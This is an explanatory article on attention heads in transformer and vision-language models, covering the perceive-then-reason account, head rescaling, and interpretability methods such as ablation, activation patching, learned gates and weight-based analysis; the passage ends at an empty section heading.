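# Do attention heads specialise by depth, and can rescaling them change what a model does?

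## What is an attention head, and what would it mean for one to have a function?

An attention head is a small component of the transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, each containing several heads that run in parallel. The original model had eight heads per layer, and many later models have dozens. A head's basic action is to move information from some positions in the input to others. Any roles the heads have emerge in training rather than being assigned, so researchers have to work them out from the trained model. After inspecting some examples, Vaswani and colleagues remarked that individual heads had clearly learned different tasks and that many seemed to follow the structure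 of the sentence.

### How a transformer layer works

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original design and thousands in large models. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every later component adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless some component removes it.

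Take one head and one position, i. The head multiplies the vector there, $x_i$, by a learned matrix to get a query. At every position j that it can read from, it computes a key and a value in the same way, with two other matrices. (In a model that generates text, those positions are i itself and everything before it.) The dot product of query and key gives a score for how well the two match. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix:

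$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $q_i = W_Q x_i$, $k_j = W_K x_j$ and $v_j = W_V x_j$. The query and key vectors have dimension $d_k$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls.

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ determine how much the head reads from each position, and the head output $o_i$ is what it adds to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, because one pair of matrices determines where information comes from and another pair determines what information is moved. A head can therefore put nearly all its weight on one token and still contribute almost nothing, if that token's value vector is close to zero.

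With H heads in the layer, the stream changes in two steps:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_i^{h}, \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{FFN}(x_i')$$

FFN is the feedforward block, a small network that acts on each position separately. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, write the layer in this form and leave out the normalisation steps, which adjust the size of the vectors between blocks. For the attention step, Vaswani and colleagues had instead joined the heads' results end to end and multiplied the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which turns the product into the sum above. All heads in a layer read the same input and do not affect one another.

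Current models depart from this scheme in two ways that matter for studying heads. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that most large models now let groups of query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Each query head still has its own weights and output. Many recent models also replace softmax attention in some layers with linear attention, which updates a fixed-size memory as it processes the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Those layers have no table of attention weights, so methods that sort heads by where they attend cannot be used on them.

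### Turning a head up or down

Because the heads' outputs simply add up, one can multiply any of them by a number before adding it. This number is the head's gain, $g_h$:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} g_h\, o_i^{h}$$

A gain of 1 leaves the model as it was, 0 removes the head, and anything above 1 amplifies it.

Suppose a layer has two heads and the stream has only two numbers, a score for the answer "red" followed by a score for "blue". The stream starts at (1, 1). Head A reads from two positions with attention scores of 1.1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If those positions supply (4, 0) and (0, 4), head A outputs (3, 1). Suppose head B outputs (−1, 2), with its gain fixed at 1.

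| Gain of head A | Stream after the heads | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 3) | blue |
| 1 | (3, 4) | blue |
| 1.5 | (4.5, 4.5) | tie |
| 2 | (6, 5) | red |

Doubling head A's output flips the answer, though the head still reads from the same places in the same proportions. The gain also doubles the part of the output that favours "blue", because amplification scales everything a head writes and cannot strengthen the useful part alone.

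In a real model the arithmetic is this simple only within the layer. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (Lu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that raises the gains of selected heads above 1, and points out that the change also affects later layers. The new sum passes through normalisation and then through every later layer, and neither responds in proportion to the gain.

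### How an image becomes tokens

A vision-language model has three main parts, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Bring Reason to Vision* (2025). A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, roughly one for each patch of the picture. A projector, usually a small feedforward network, converts these into vectors that the language model can take as input, called visual tokens. The language model then runs the same layers over the visual tokens and the tokens of the question, which sit in a single sequence.

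A head can thus put some of its weight on the image and the rest on the text. Its visual attention share is the fraction that falls on visual tokens, so a head with a share of 0.3 draws 30% of its weighted average from image positions. The share depends only on the positions a head attends to, which are an imperfect guide to the information it uses. If an early head copies information from a visual token into the stream at a text token, a deeper head can use that information about the image while attending only to text.

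### The perceive-then-reason account

Lu and colleagues build their method on the perceive-then-reason account, in which early layers of the language model extract evidence from the image and deeper layers reason over it. They give two reasons for this account. The first is that the architecture uses an encoder for perception and then a language model for reasoning, so attention inside the language model might follow the same order. This is only an analogy, since the encoder finishes before the language model's first layer runs.

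Lu and colleagues also rely on a handful of earlier experiments. Other groups had found that removing heads with a high visual attention share hurt performance on image tasks more than removing random heads did, and that such heads were especially common in shallow and middle layers. Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, had tracked attention to visual tokens across layers. Lu and colleagues summarise the result as the model scanning the image broadly in early layers, focusing more sharply in the middle layers while the visual share stays high, and turning to text near the end. But Bi and colleagues report that attention to visual tokens already diminishes and grows more diffuse toward the middle layers. They also report that models from different families have distinctly different visual heads.

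Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern by studying layers rather than heads. They took LLaVA, a vision-language model built on the language model LLaMA, and restored LLaMA's original weights one layer at a time. Accuracy on general questions about images fell most when they did this in early layers. They then blended in weights from a model specialised in mathematics and undid the blend layer by layer. Accuracy on mathematical questions fell mainly when they did this from about the fifth layer onward. These swaps locate what a particular round of training or merging added, but the whole computation may also depend on other layers. When Chen and colleagues instead disabled entire layers, early-to-middle layers mattered most for both kinds of question. Their explanation is that a model must perceive an image correctly before it can answer any question about it.

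A claim about a layer also doesn't establish what its individual heads do, because an average over the layer can hide differences between them. Tan and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to the correct answer when a model had to retrieve a fact from a long text. Within a layer, a few heads contributed substantially and many were nearly inactive, while the output of whole layers changed gradually with depth.

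### Older findings: a pipeline and a surplus

The idea that depth tracks a sequence of processing steps is older than vision-language models. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for such a sequence in BERT, a transformer that reads whole sentences at once. They froze the model and trained probes, small classifiers that predict a label from the model's internal vectors, on eight labelling tasks. Each probe used a learned mixture of layers, and the average depth of that mixture showed where the relevant information was easiest to find. In the 24-layer version, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

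The order held on average, but individual sentences could depart from it. For a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled Toronto as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the team, only after identifying Toronto as the thing being "smoked". Grammatical information sat in a few layers, whereas semantic information was spread across nearly all of them. Tenney and colleagues warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

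Two studies from the same month in 2019 tested attention heads by removing them. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by 0 or 1, which is a gain restricted to two values. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of an English-to-French translation model, only 8 caused a statistically significant change when removed individually, and 4 of those removals improved the translations. When removing many heads together, Michel and colleagues could take out about 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of BERT's, without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that. They chose the order of removal by measuring how strongly the model's error responded to a small change in each head's gain. This measure also gives a first estimate of the effect of rescaling a head slightly, but they ignored its sign and so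 could not tell helpful heads from harmful ones.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put a scalar gate on each head, a direct forerunner of the gain. Training pushed the gates toward 0 or 1, with a penalty for every head left open. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model lowered its BLEU, a translation-quality score from 0 to 100, by only 0.15 points. Among the last heads to be removed, some attended to the neighbouring word, some followed a grammatical relation such as verb to object, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. Voita and colleagues retrained the encoder as they pruned it, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the removed ones had done. That probably explains much of why they could remove a larger share of heads than the 20% Michel and colleagues removed without retraining,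 though the models also differed.

Zheng and colleagues consider many conclusions about heads in BERT-era models outdated, and the exact percentages surely do not carry over to current systems. The surplus of heads is less surprising than it first seemed. In the theoretical model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), which has H heads and F hidden features to detect, close to H − F heads can be removed without much loss, leaving about one head per feature.

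### What "this head does X" can mean

Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant *given the rest of the model*. If two heads do the same work, removing either one changes little, but that doesn't mean neither does anything. Saying "this head does X" conflates at least four claims.

- Activity: the head is active during X. It attends to the relevant tokens, or its output takes a characteristic form, when the model performs X.
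- Necessity: X fails without the head.
- Steerability: changing the head changes X in a predictable direction.
- Exclusivity: the head does nothing else.

A head's activity is the easiest evidence of its function to observe, but also the weakest. A high visual attention share does not even show that a head focuses on the relevant part of an image. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) points out that a head can attend strongly to the whole image but spread its weight too evenly to single out the region the question is about.

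Necessity and steerability are different properties, and each needs its own intervention to test it. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested both on the same heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open vision-language model. They used 12 variants of an attention score to pick 100 heads each, then compared every set with random heads from the same layers. To test necessity, they stopped the chosen heads from attending to the image during multiple-choice questions about photographs. With the two best sets, the probability of the correct answer fell by about 0.12, while random sets had almost no effect. To test steerability, they forced the heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four and checked whether the model's answer matched that picture. None of the 12 sets reliably beat the random ones, even though some of these heads had proved necessary.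 Kadir and Sonntag steered at a single strength, and they redirected attention instead of multiplying the heads' outputs, so their result does not settle what a change of gain would do.

Exclusivity, the claim that a head has only one function, is the hardest to establish because the head may do something else on untested inputs. Voita and colleagues found heads that followed more than one grammatical relation. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) notes in its review of later work that a head's effect can also depend on the context and on what other heads are doing. Exclusivity matters for rescaling because changing a head's gain also changes any other functions it has.

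### Two meanings of "symbolic"

"Symbolic" is another ambiguous word, used in the reasoning half of the perceive-then-reason account. Lu and colleagues write that deeper layers shift toward "symbolic reasoning over text", but they measure a low visual attention share, so "symbolic" here means attending to words rather than to the image.

In cognitive science and in much work on text-only models, "symbolic" has a stricter meaning. A symbolic operation is a computation over abstract variables, which stays the same when the particular tokens change. For example, someone who sees "dog, cat, dog" and then "lamp, tree" can complete the second sequence with "lamp" by applying the rule that the third item repeats the first. Researchers who speak of symbol abstraction heads use the word in this sense.

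Neither property implies the other. A head that always copies the previous word attends only to text but needs no variable. A head that represented "same as the first item" for a row of pictured shapes would be symbolic in the demanding sense and could have a high visual attention share. Lu and colleagues label reasoning heads by their depth and attention to text, so a head can carry that label whether or not it computes over variables.

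## How do researchers find out what a head does?

Researchers can record where a head attends, test what its output encodes, or change the output and see what happens to the model's answer. Lu and colleagues label perception and reasoning heads by depth and attention alone. This approach takes the least work because all the data comes from ordinary runs of the model. Changing a head's output takes more work, but it can show that the model's answer depends on that head.

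### Where a head attends

If V is the set of visual tokens, a head's visual attention share at position i is

$$S_i = \sum_{j \in V} a_{ij}$$

Lu and colleagues write the formula for a single position but describe an average over all positions. In a model that places the image before the question, positions inside the image cannot attend to the question, so including them raises the average.

Two heads with the same share can still attend very differently. Suppose the input has ten tokens, four from the image and six from the question:

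| | Weights on the four image tokens | Total weight on text | Visual attention share | Entropy over the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.57, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Head B | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The last column measures concentration. To compute it, divide each image weight by the share, so that the four numbers $p_j$ sum to 1, and take their entropy relative to its maximum:

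$$C_i = -\frac{1}{\ln |V|}\sum_{j \in V} p_j \ln p_j$$

A value near 0 means that one token receives almost all the attention, and 1 means that attention is spread evenly. Other statistics, such as kurtosis, serve the same purpose. Kurtosis is high when a few values are far above the rest, and *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning in text models, uses it to rank heads.

Neither share nor concentration takes the value vectors into account. Suppose that head A's value vectors, once multiplied by the output matrix, all point in the same direction, with length 0.1 for image tokens and 2 for text tokens. The image then adds 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the output and the text adds 0.40 × 2 = 0.80, so the image supplies only 7% of the output even though it gets 60% of the attention.

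Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, turn this into a general measure. Writing $\tilde v_j$ for the value vector after the output matrix, they define the contribution of token j to a head's output as

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

The contributions sum to 1, and a token whose vector points against the output has a negative contribution. A token can receive a lot of attention but contribute little. The best-known example is the attention sink, usually the first token of the input, which many heads attend to heavily although it adds little to their output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by different measures and removed them in that order in four language models. Their contribution weights identified the important tokens best, and raw attention weights did worst. They left sinks out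 of this comparison because deleting them damages a model disproportionately. They argue that sinks keep a head's output small when nothing in the input is relevant to that head.

Even a correct account of a head's output does not show whether later layers use it. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the main object in a photograph and estimated each head's contribution to the answer by disabling many combinations of heads. They found no significant correlation between a head's contribution and its attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed little to the answer. This casts doubt on the "perception head" label, which is applied to early heads with a high visual attention share, although naming one object is much simpler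 than the reasoning problems Lu and colleagues had in mind.

The concentration of a head's attention also doesn't reliably show how much the model depends on that head. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer had equally concentrated attention, but removing one had a large effect and removing the other did not.

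### What a head's output contains

Tenney and colleagues trained their probes on whole layers, but such a classifier can also take a single head's output $o$ at a chosen position as its input:

$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(W o + b)$$

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a label from a head's output. If it does better than chance on new examples, the output contains information about the label. Researchers have built datasets such as CogQA and CogVision to train probes for functions like recall and inference.

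A probe's result depends partly on the classifier. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Head Gating* that a simple probe may miss information that is present, while a complex one may learn accidental patterns in the data. A more serious problem is that even a perfect classifier shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Suppose a head writes two numbers, the second of which records whether the image contains a dog, and every later component reads only the first. A probe would detect dogs with 100% accuracy, but erasing the second number would not change what the model does.

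Conversely, performance can fall while the probe stays perfect. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads with human brain recordings on a pattern-completion task, in which AAABAAA should be followed by B. When they removed 130 heads that attend to the repeated items in Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points. A probe could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later heads every time, so the model had not lost the information that the probe measured.

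Representational similarity analysis resembles probing but needs no trained classifier. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) used it in *Causality ≠ Invariance* to look for heads that represent a concept, such as "opposite of", regardless of the language or question format. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, then checked whether pairs that shared a concept had more similar outputs. A high score shows that the head's outputs are organised by concept, but, as with a successful probe, it does not show that the model relies on that organisation.

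### What a small change would do

Michel and colleagues ranked heads by the size of a gradient score, which is the slope of the model's error with respect to a head's gain. With L as the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, the score is

$$I_h = \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_h}\right|_{g_h = 1} = \sum_i o_i^h \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i^h}$$

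A negative score means that turning the head up should reduce the error. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores of all heads at once, which makes this far cheaper than testing heads one at a time. To predict the loss at another gain, one extends the slope in a straight line:

$$L(g_h) \approx L(1) + (g_h - 1)\, I_h$$

The two-head layer from the previous section shows how accurate that line is. Head A outputs (3, 1), where the first number adds to the score for "red" and the second to the score for "blue". When its gain is g, the score for "red" exceeds the score for "blue" by 2g − 3. If "red" is correct, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{3-2g})$. At gain 1, the loss is 1.31 and its slope is −1.46.

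| Gain of head A | Loss predicted from the slope | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 2 | −0.15 | 0.31 |

The prediction is accurate for a 10% increase. For a doubling it gives a negative loss, which is impossible.

Gradient scores can also miss an essential head. Suppose head A wrote (15, 5) instead. The model would give "red" a probability close to 1, and the slope would shrink to about −0.009 because there would be hardly any error left to reduce. Removing the head would still raise the loss from almost 0 to 3.05. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) makes the general point that gradients describe only the effects of small changes to the model's current state and can misjudge a component's overall importance. Gradients are better suited to a rescaling method that changes gains by a few per cent than to a search for essential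 heads.

### Removing a head

Ablation replaces a head's output and measures how much worse the model becomes:

$$\Delta_h = L(\text{head } h \text{ replaced}) - L(\text{model intact})$$

There are several possible replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which is a gain of 0.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of inputs.
- Resampled ablation uses the head's output on another input, drawn at random.

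Mean ablation and zero ablation remove different things. Suppose a head writes 5.2 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4.8 when it is singular, so later layers were trained on values near 5. Mean ablation writes 5.0 every time, which removes only the distinction between singular and plural. Zero ablation also removes the constant 5, so later layers receive a value they never received in training. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resampled ablation for this reason, since they remove what varies across the reference inputs and keep what stays constant. The result therefore depends on which reference inputs are chosen.

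Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm. It can remove information about the input, which they call deletion, or insert false or incoherent information, which they call spoofing, for instance by making later layers treat the input as a different one. To minimise spoofing, they searched for the constant output that does the least damage, a method they called optimal ablation. They tested it on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads, using sentences in which the model must work out which of two people received something. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling, so most of the damage measured by the usual methods was spoofing.

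The choice of ablation method also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as a benchmark, which takes the replacement from a nearly identical sentence with different names. The rankings under mean and resampled ablation each had a correlation of about 0.83 with the benchmark, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

The choice between zero and mean ablation does not always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that are important for school mathematics problems. Removing them cut performance by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, while removing five random heads cut it by about 6%. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), however, mean ablation lowered a model's score from about 60 to about 50 whether the researchers removed supposed reasoning heads or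 a comparison group, so it did not distinguish between the two. They returned to zero ablation, acknowledging that it shows only the effect of complete removal.

#### Errors in carrying out an ablation

Some ablations miss their target because they are applied at the wrong point in the layer. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the shared output matrix had combined the heads, which deleted a mixture of all of them. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.06), and the two versions had none of their five most important heads in common. Rescaling a head also has to happen before the output matrix, which is where Lu and colleagues apply their gains.

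Huang also shows how accuracy can hide an effect. GPT-2 small answered 0% of a set of arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it scored 99.5%, and removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing any answer. The log-probability of the correct answer is more informative in both cases.

To find out whether an effect is unusually large, Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. Any claim about depth needs the same-layer comparison, because otherwise an effect of the layer could be mistaken for an effect of the head. Huang then measured whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic.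 The evidence that they did was weak (p = 0.08) and became weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.27), so the heads clearly matter but may be important for almost every task, not copying in particular.

#### When no single head seems to matter

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim and colleagues found that for 80% of images no single head accounted for more than 5% of the model's score for the correct object. Several heads may carry the same information, or the remaining heads may compensate when one is removed, which is known as self-repair.

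Kim and colleagues therefore disabled many random combinations of heads and fitted a linear regression:

$$\hat\pi(x) = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h$$

Here $x_h$ is 1 if head h is intact and 0 if it is disabled, and $\hat\pi$ is the predicted score for the correct object. The coefficient $\theta_h$ estimates the head's contribution averaged over many states of the rest of the model. This sum explained more than 77% of the variation on average in all ten models. It also identified smaller sets of heads that could sustain the right answer than attention weights or one-at-a-time ablation did. However, the method needs many runs, and a sum of separate contributions cannot represent two heads that work only in combination.

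### Transplanting an activation

Activation patching tests whether a head carries the information that determines which of two answers the model gives. The researcher takes two inputs that differ in one respect, runs the model on the first, and saves the head's output. The researcher then runs the model on the second input, replacing the head's output with the saved one.

Take "The capital of Italy is" as the source and "The capital of France is" as the target. The model gives each possible next word a logit, a raw score that softmax later turns into a probability. Suppose the logits are these:

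| Run | Rome | Paris | Rome minus Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (Italy) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Target (France) | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Target with one head's output from the source | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

The causal mediation score is the change in the last column:

$$s_h = (\ell_{\text{Rome}} - \ell_{\text{Paris}})_{\text{patched}} - (\ell_{\text{Rome}} - \ell_{\text{Paris}})_{\text{target}} = 0.5 - (-3) = 3.5$$

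The full difference between the two inputs is 8, so this head transmits about 44% of it. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels any effect that raises both cities' logits equally, such as a general push towards place names. Ablation doesn't cancel such general effects, so a head that merely keeps the model coherent will look important for every question.

Some researchers corrupt the target prompt instead of giving it a different answer. Opiełka and colleagues showed models examples such as "hot → cold, big → small" and asked for the opposite of "clean". The corrupted prompts used unrelated pairs, such as "house → cold". As the models processed these prompts, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of "dirty" rose. A rise shows that the head can restore the missing information, but not that the model needs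 that head. In the tabular model, among the heads numbered 2 in each layer, patching had its largest effect at layer 6 and ablation at layer 0.

Patching depends on a pair of inputs that differ in just one respect. Nam and colleagues observe that such pairs are easy to make for sentences built from a template and very hard to make for open-ended mathematics, where any two problems differ in more than one respect. The method's clearest successes are therefore on small artificial tasks, including the ABA and ABB word patterns that researchers use to study symbolic operations.

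Patching every head of a large model is also slow. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with a gradient estimate:

$$s_h \approx (o_h^{\text{source}} - o_h^{\text{target}}) \cdot \nabla_{o_h} m$$

Here m is the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference, and the gradient comes from the target run. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) explains that two forward passes and one backward pass cover all the heads, whereas full patching needs a separate run for each. One can also take the gradient from the source run, and in that study of multimodal models the two versions mostly selected the same top heads.

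Pinier and colleagues checked the estimate against full patching in Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods' effect sizes had a correlation of 0.98, and 95% of their top 20 heads were the same. The correlation between the complete rankings was only 0.60, probably because most of the model's 5,120 heads have effects close to zero, so small errors can change their order. The estimate is therefore good for finding the strongest heads but poor for ranking the rest.

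### Learning which heads to keep

Ablation and patching usually test one head while all others stay as they are. Causal Head Gating, the method of Nam and colleagues, instead adjusts the gains of all heads together. Each head gets a gate G between 0 and 1, as in the pruning study by Voita and colleagues, but the model's own weights stay frozen. Training changes only the gates, so as to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

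The first term rewards correct answers. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with the gate but is limited in size, so a positive λ pushes the gates towards 1 and a negative λ pushes them towards 0. If a head has no effect on the task, the first term doesn't move its gate. Without the second term, that gate could stay near 1, which would look like evidence that the head is important.

Nam and colleagues first train without the nudge. From that common starting point they train twice more, once with positive λ to obtain gates $G^+$ and once with negative λ to obtain $G^-$. The two values together determine a head's role:

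| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: the task benefits from the head | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering: the task suffers from the head | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ |

They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, common-sense questions and syntax. They then removed heads in order of their scores, and the results matched the labels. Removing facilitating heads hurt performance, removing interfering heads improved it, and removing irrelevant heads made almost no difference.

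The labels were much less stable than this suggests. Nam and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds. On the syntax task, 68–73% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, but at most 1.5% were in all ten. In mathematics, which seems to need more of the model, between 18% and 38% were facilitating in all ten. They explain this by proposing that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that the seed determines which set the training finds. A label from a single run therefore describes a head's role in one sufficient set, and another set may not need that head.

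The basic method shows that a head matters for a task, but not what the head computes. A contrastive version narrows this down by training the gates to preserve one form of a task while destroying another. Nam and colleagues used it to separate following an instruction from inferring the task from examples. They trained the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the held-out task was turning singular nouns into plurals, gates trained to destroy instruction-following reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%. Gates trained to do the opposite were less selective, reducing accuracy with examples to 0% but also accuracy with instructions to 21%.

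Causal Head Gating provides no direct evidence about amplification because its gates cannot exceed 1. A facilitating head is one that should not be turned down, but the method does not test whether raising its gain to 1.2 would improve the model.

Other groups have begun to build on the method. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) use learned gates to find heads behind confident mistakes, then set six to eight heads to zero. Under their formula, a head is "interfering" when its gate is high under the nudge towards 1 and low under the nudge towards 0, a pattern Nam and colleagues call irrelevant. Their text also gives the nudge the opposite sign from their equation. Neither problem changes which heads they switch off, because their selection depends only on whether both gates are high and on the larger of the two values. But their counts of interfering heads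 would not be comparable with those of Nam and colleagues.

### Reading a function from the weights

All these methods observe a model on particular inputs, so they can overlook anything a head does on others. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid this with MAPS, a method that never runs the model. It combines the head's value and output matrices, $W_{VO}$, with the matrix E that turns tokens into vectors and the matrix U that turns vectors back into scores for tokens:

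$$M = E\, W_{VO}\, U$$

The entry of M for "France" and "Paris" estimates how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when it attends to "France". To test for a relation R, such as country to capital, MAPS takes a list $D_R$ of known pairs and counts how often the right target t is among the k highest-scoring tokens for the source s:

$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbf{1}\,[\,t \in \text{top-}k(M_s)\,]$$

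If the capital is in the top ten for 12 countries out of 40, the score is 0.30. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 0.15.

Researchers tested 20 relations in six language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores for most relations correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 with what the heads actually promoted when the model processed the source word alone. The correlation was weaker for some relations when heads could also attend to the surrounding text. It fell from 0.67 to 0.36 for mapping a word to its last letter.

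Ablation gave stronger support. In Pythia 12B, removing the country-to-capital heads reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads left it at 95%. Performance on unrelated tasks stayed the same. For some other relations, removing the heads also reduced accuracy on unrelated tasks. For example, removing the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives lowered accuracy on control tasks from 92% to 63%.

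MAPS also found every head that earlier studies of two small GPT-2 models had linked to copying names or recalling capitals. It found another 25 similar heads in one model and 46 in the other. The earlier studies each covered one task, and the additional heads may be active in other tasks.

MAPS has limitations that matter for claims about depth. It ignores the query and key matrices, so it shows what a head would write about a token but not when the head attends to it. It also works only for operations that can be expressed as pairs of words. When Elhelo and Geva asked GPT-4o to describe heads from their strongest word pairs, it found a pattern in 60–96% of heads in middle and upper layers, but only 20–60% in the earliest and last ones. They suggest that early layers compute general features that do not correspond to words. The lack of recognisable functions in early layers may therefore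 be due to the method as much as the model. Visual tokens are not in the vocabulary, so MAPS cannot directly score what a head does with an image.

Newer work applies the same idea to connections between heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes how multiplying one head's output weights by a later head's query, key or value weights shows whether the later head could read what the earlier one writes. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) extends this to a whole model, including its feedforward blocks, which gives 630 million possible connections in GPT-2 small. Researchers still have to run the model to find out which of the connections allowed by the weights it uses on a given input.

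### Do the methods pick the same heads?

Methods agree best when they measure nearly the same thing, as full and attribution patching do. Nam and colleagues also found that heads identified by patching had much higher facilitation scores than other heads. However, they used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 training runs, which is a lenient test because 84% of heads are facilitating or interfering in at least one run.

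Methods that measure different things can pick out almost entirely different heads. Opiełka and colleagues ranked the heads of four language models by activation patching and by representational similarity. The two rankings shared at most 4 of their top 20 heads in any model, and none in Llama-3.1-70B. Longer lists overlapped more. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rankings shared 28 of their top 100 heads, while random picks from its 1,024 heads would share about 10. Pinier and colleagues found that the heads ranked highest by similarity do matter, though less than those ranked highest by patching. On average across 17 models, removing the top heads by attribution patching lowered accuracy by up to 43 percentage points more than removing random heads did. For the top heads by similarity, the difference was up to 21 points.

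Yet Opiełka and colleagues found both kinds of head at similar depths. Two methods can therefore agree on which layers matter but choose different heads within them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) allows for this by measuring overlap separately for exact heads and for layers. Early heads made up only 2–5% of those its methods selected. Agreement on layers supports a claim about depth, but it is not evidence that a method has found the right heads to rescale.

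| Method | Question it answers | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attention share and concentration | Where does the head attend? | Ignores what the head writes and whether later layers use it |
| Probe | What information does the output contain? | The model may not use that information |
| Gradient score | What would a slight change of gain do? | Wrong for large changes, and near zero when the model is already certain |
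| Ablation | Does the model get worse without the head? | Depends on the replacement, and misses heads that others can cover for |
| Activation patching | Does the head carry the information that separates two inputs? | Needs closely matched inputs |
| Learned gates | Which heads can the task keep or lose together? | Labels change from one training run to the next |
| Reading the weights | What could the head write about a given token? | Limited to words, and weak in early layers |

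## Do early layers do the seeing in vision-language models?

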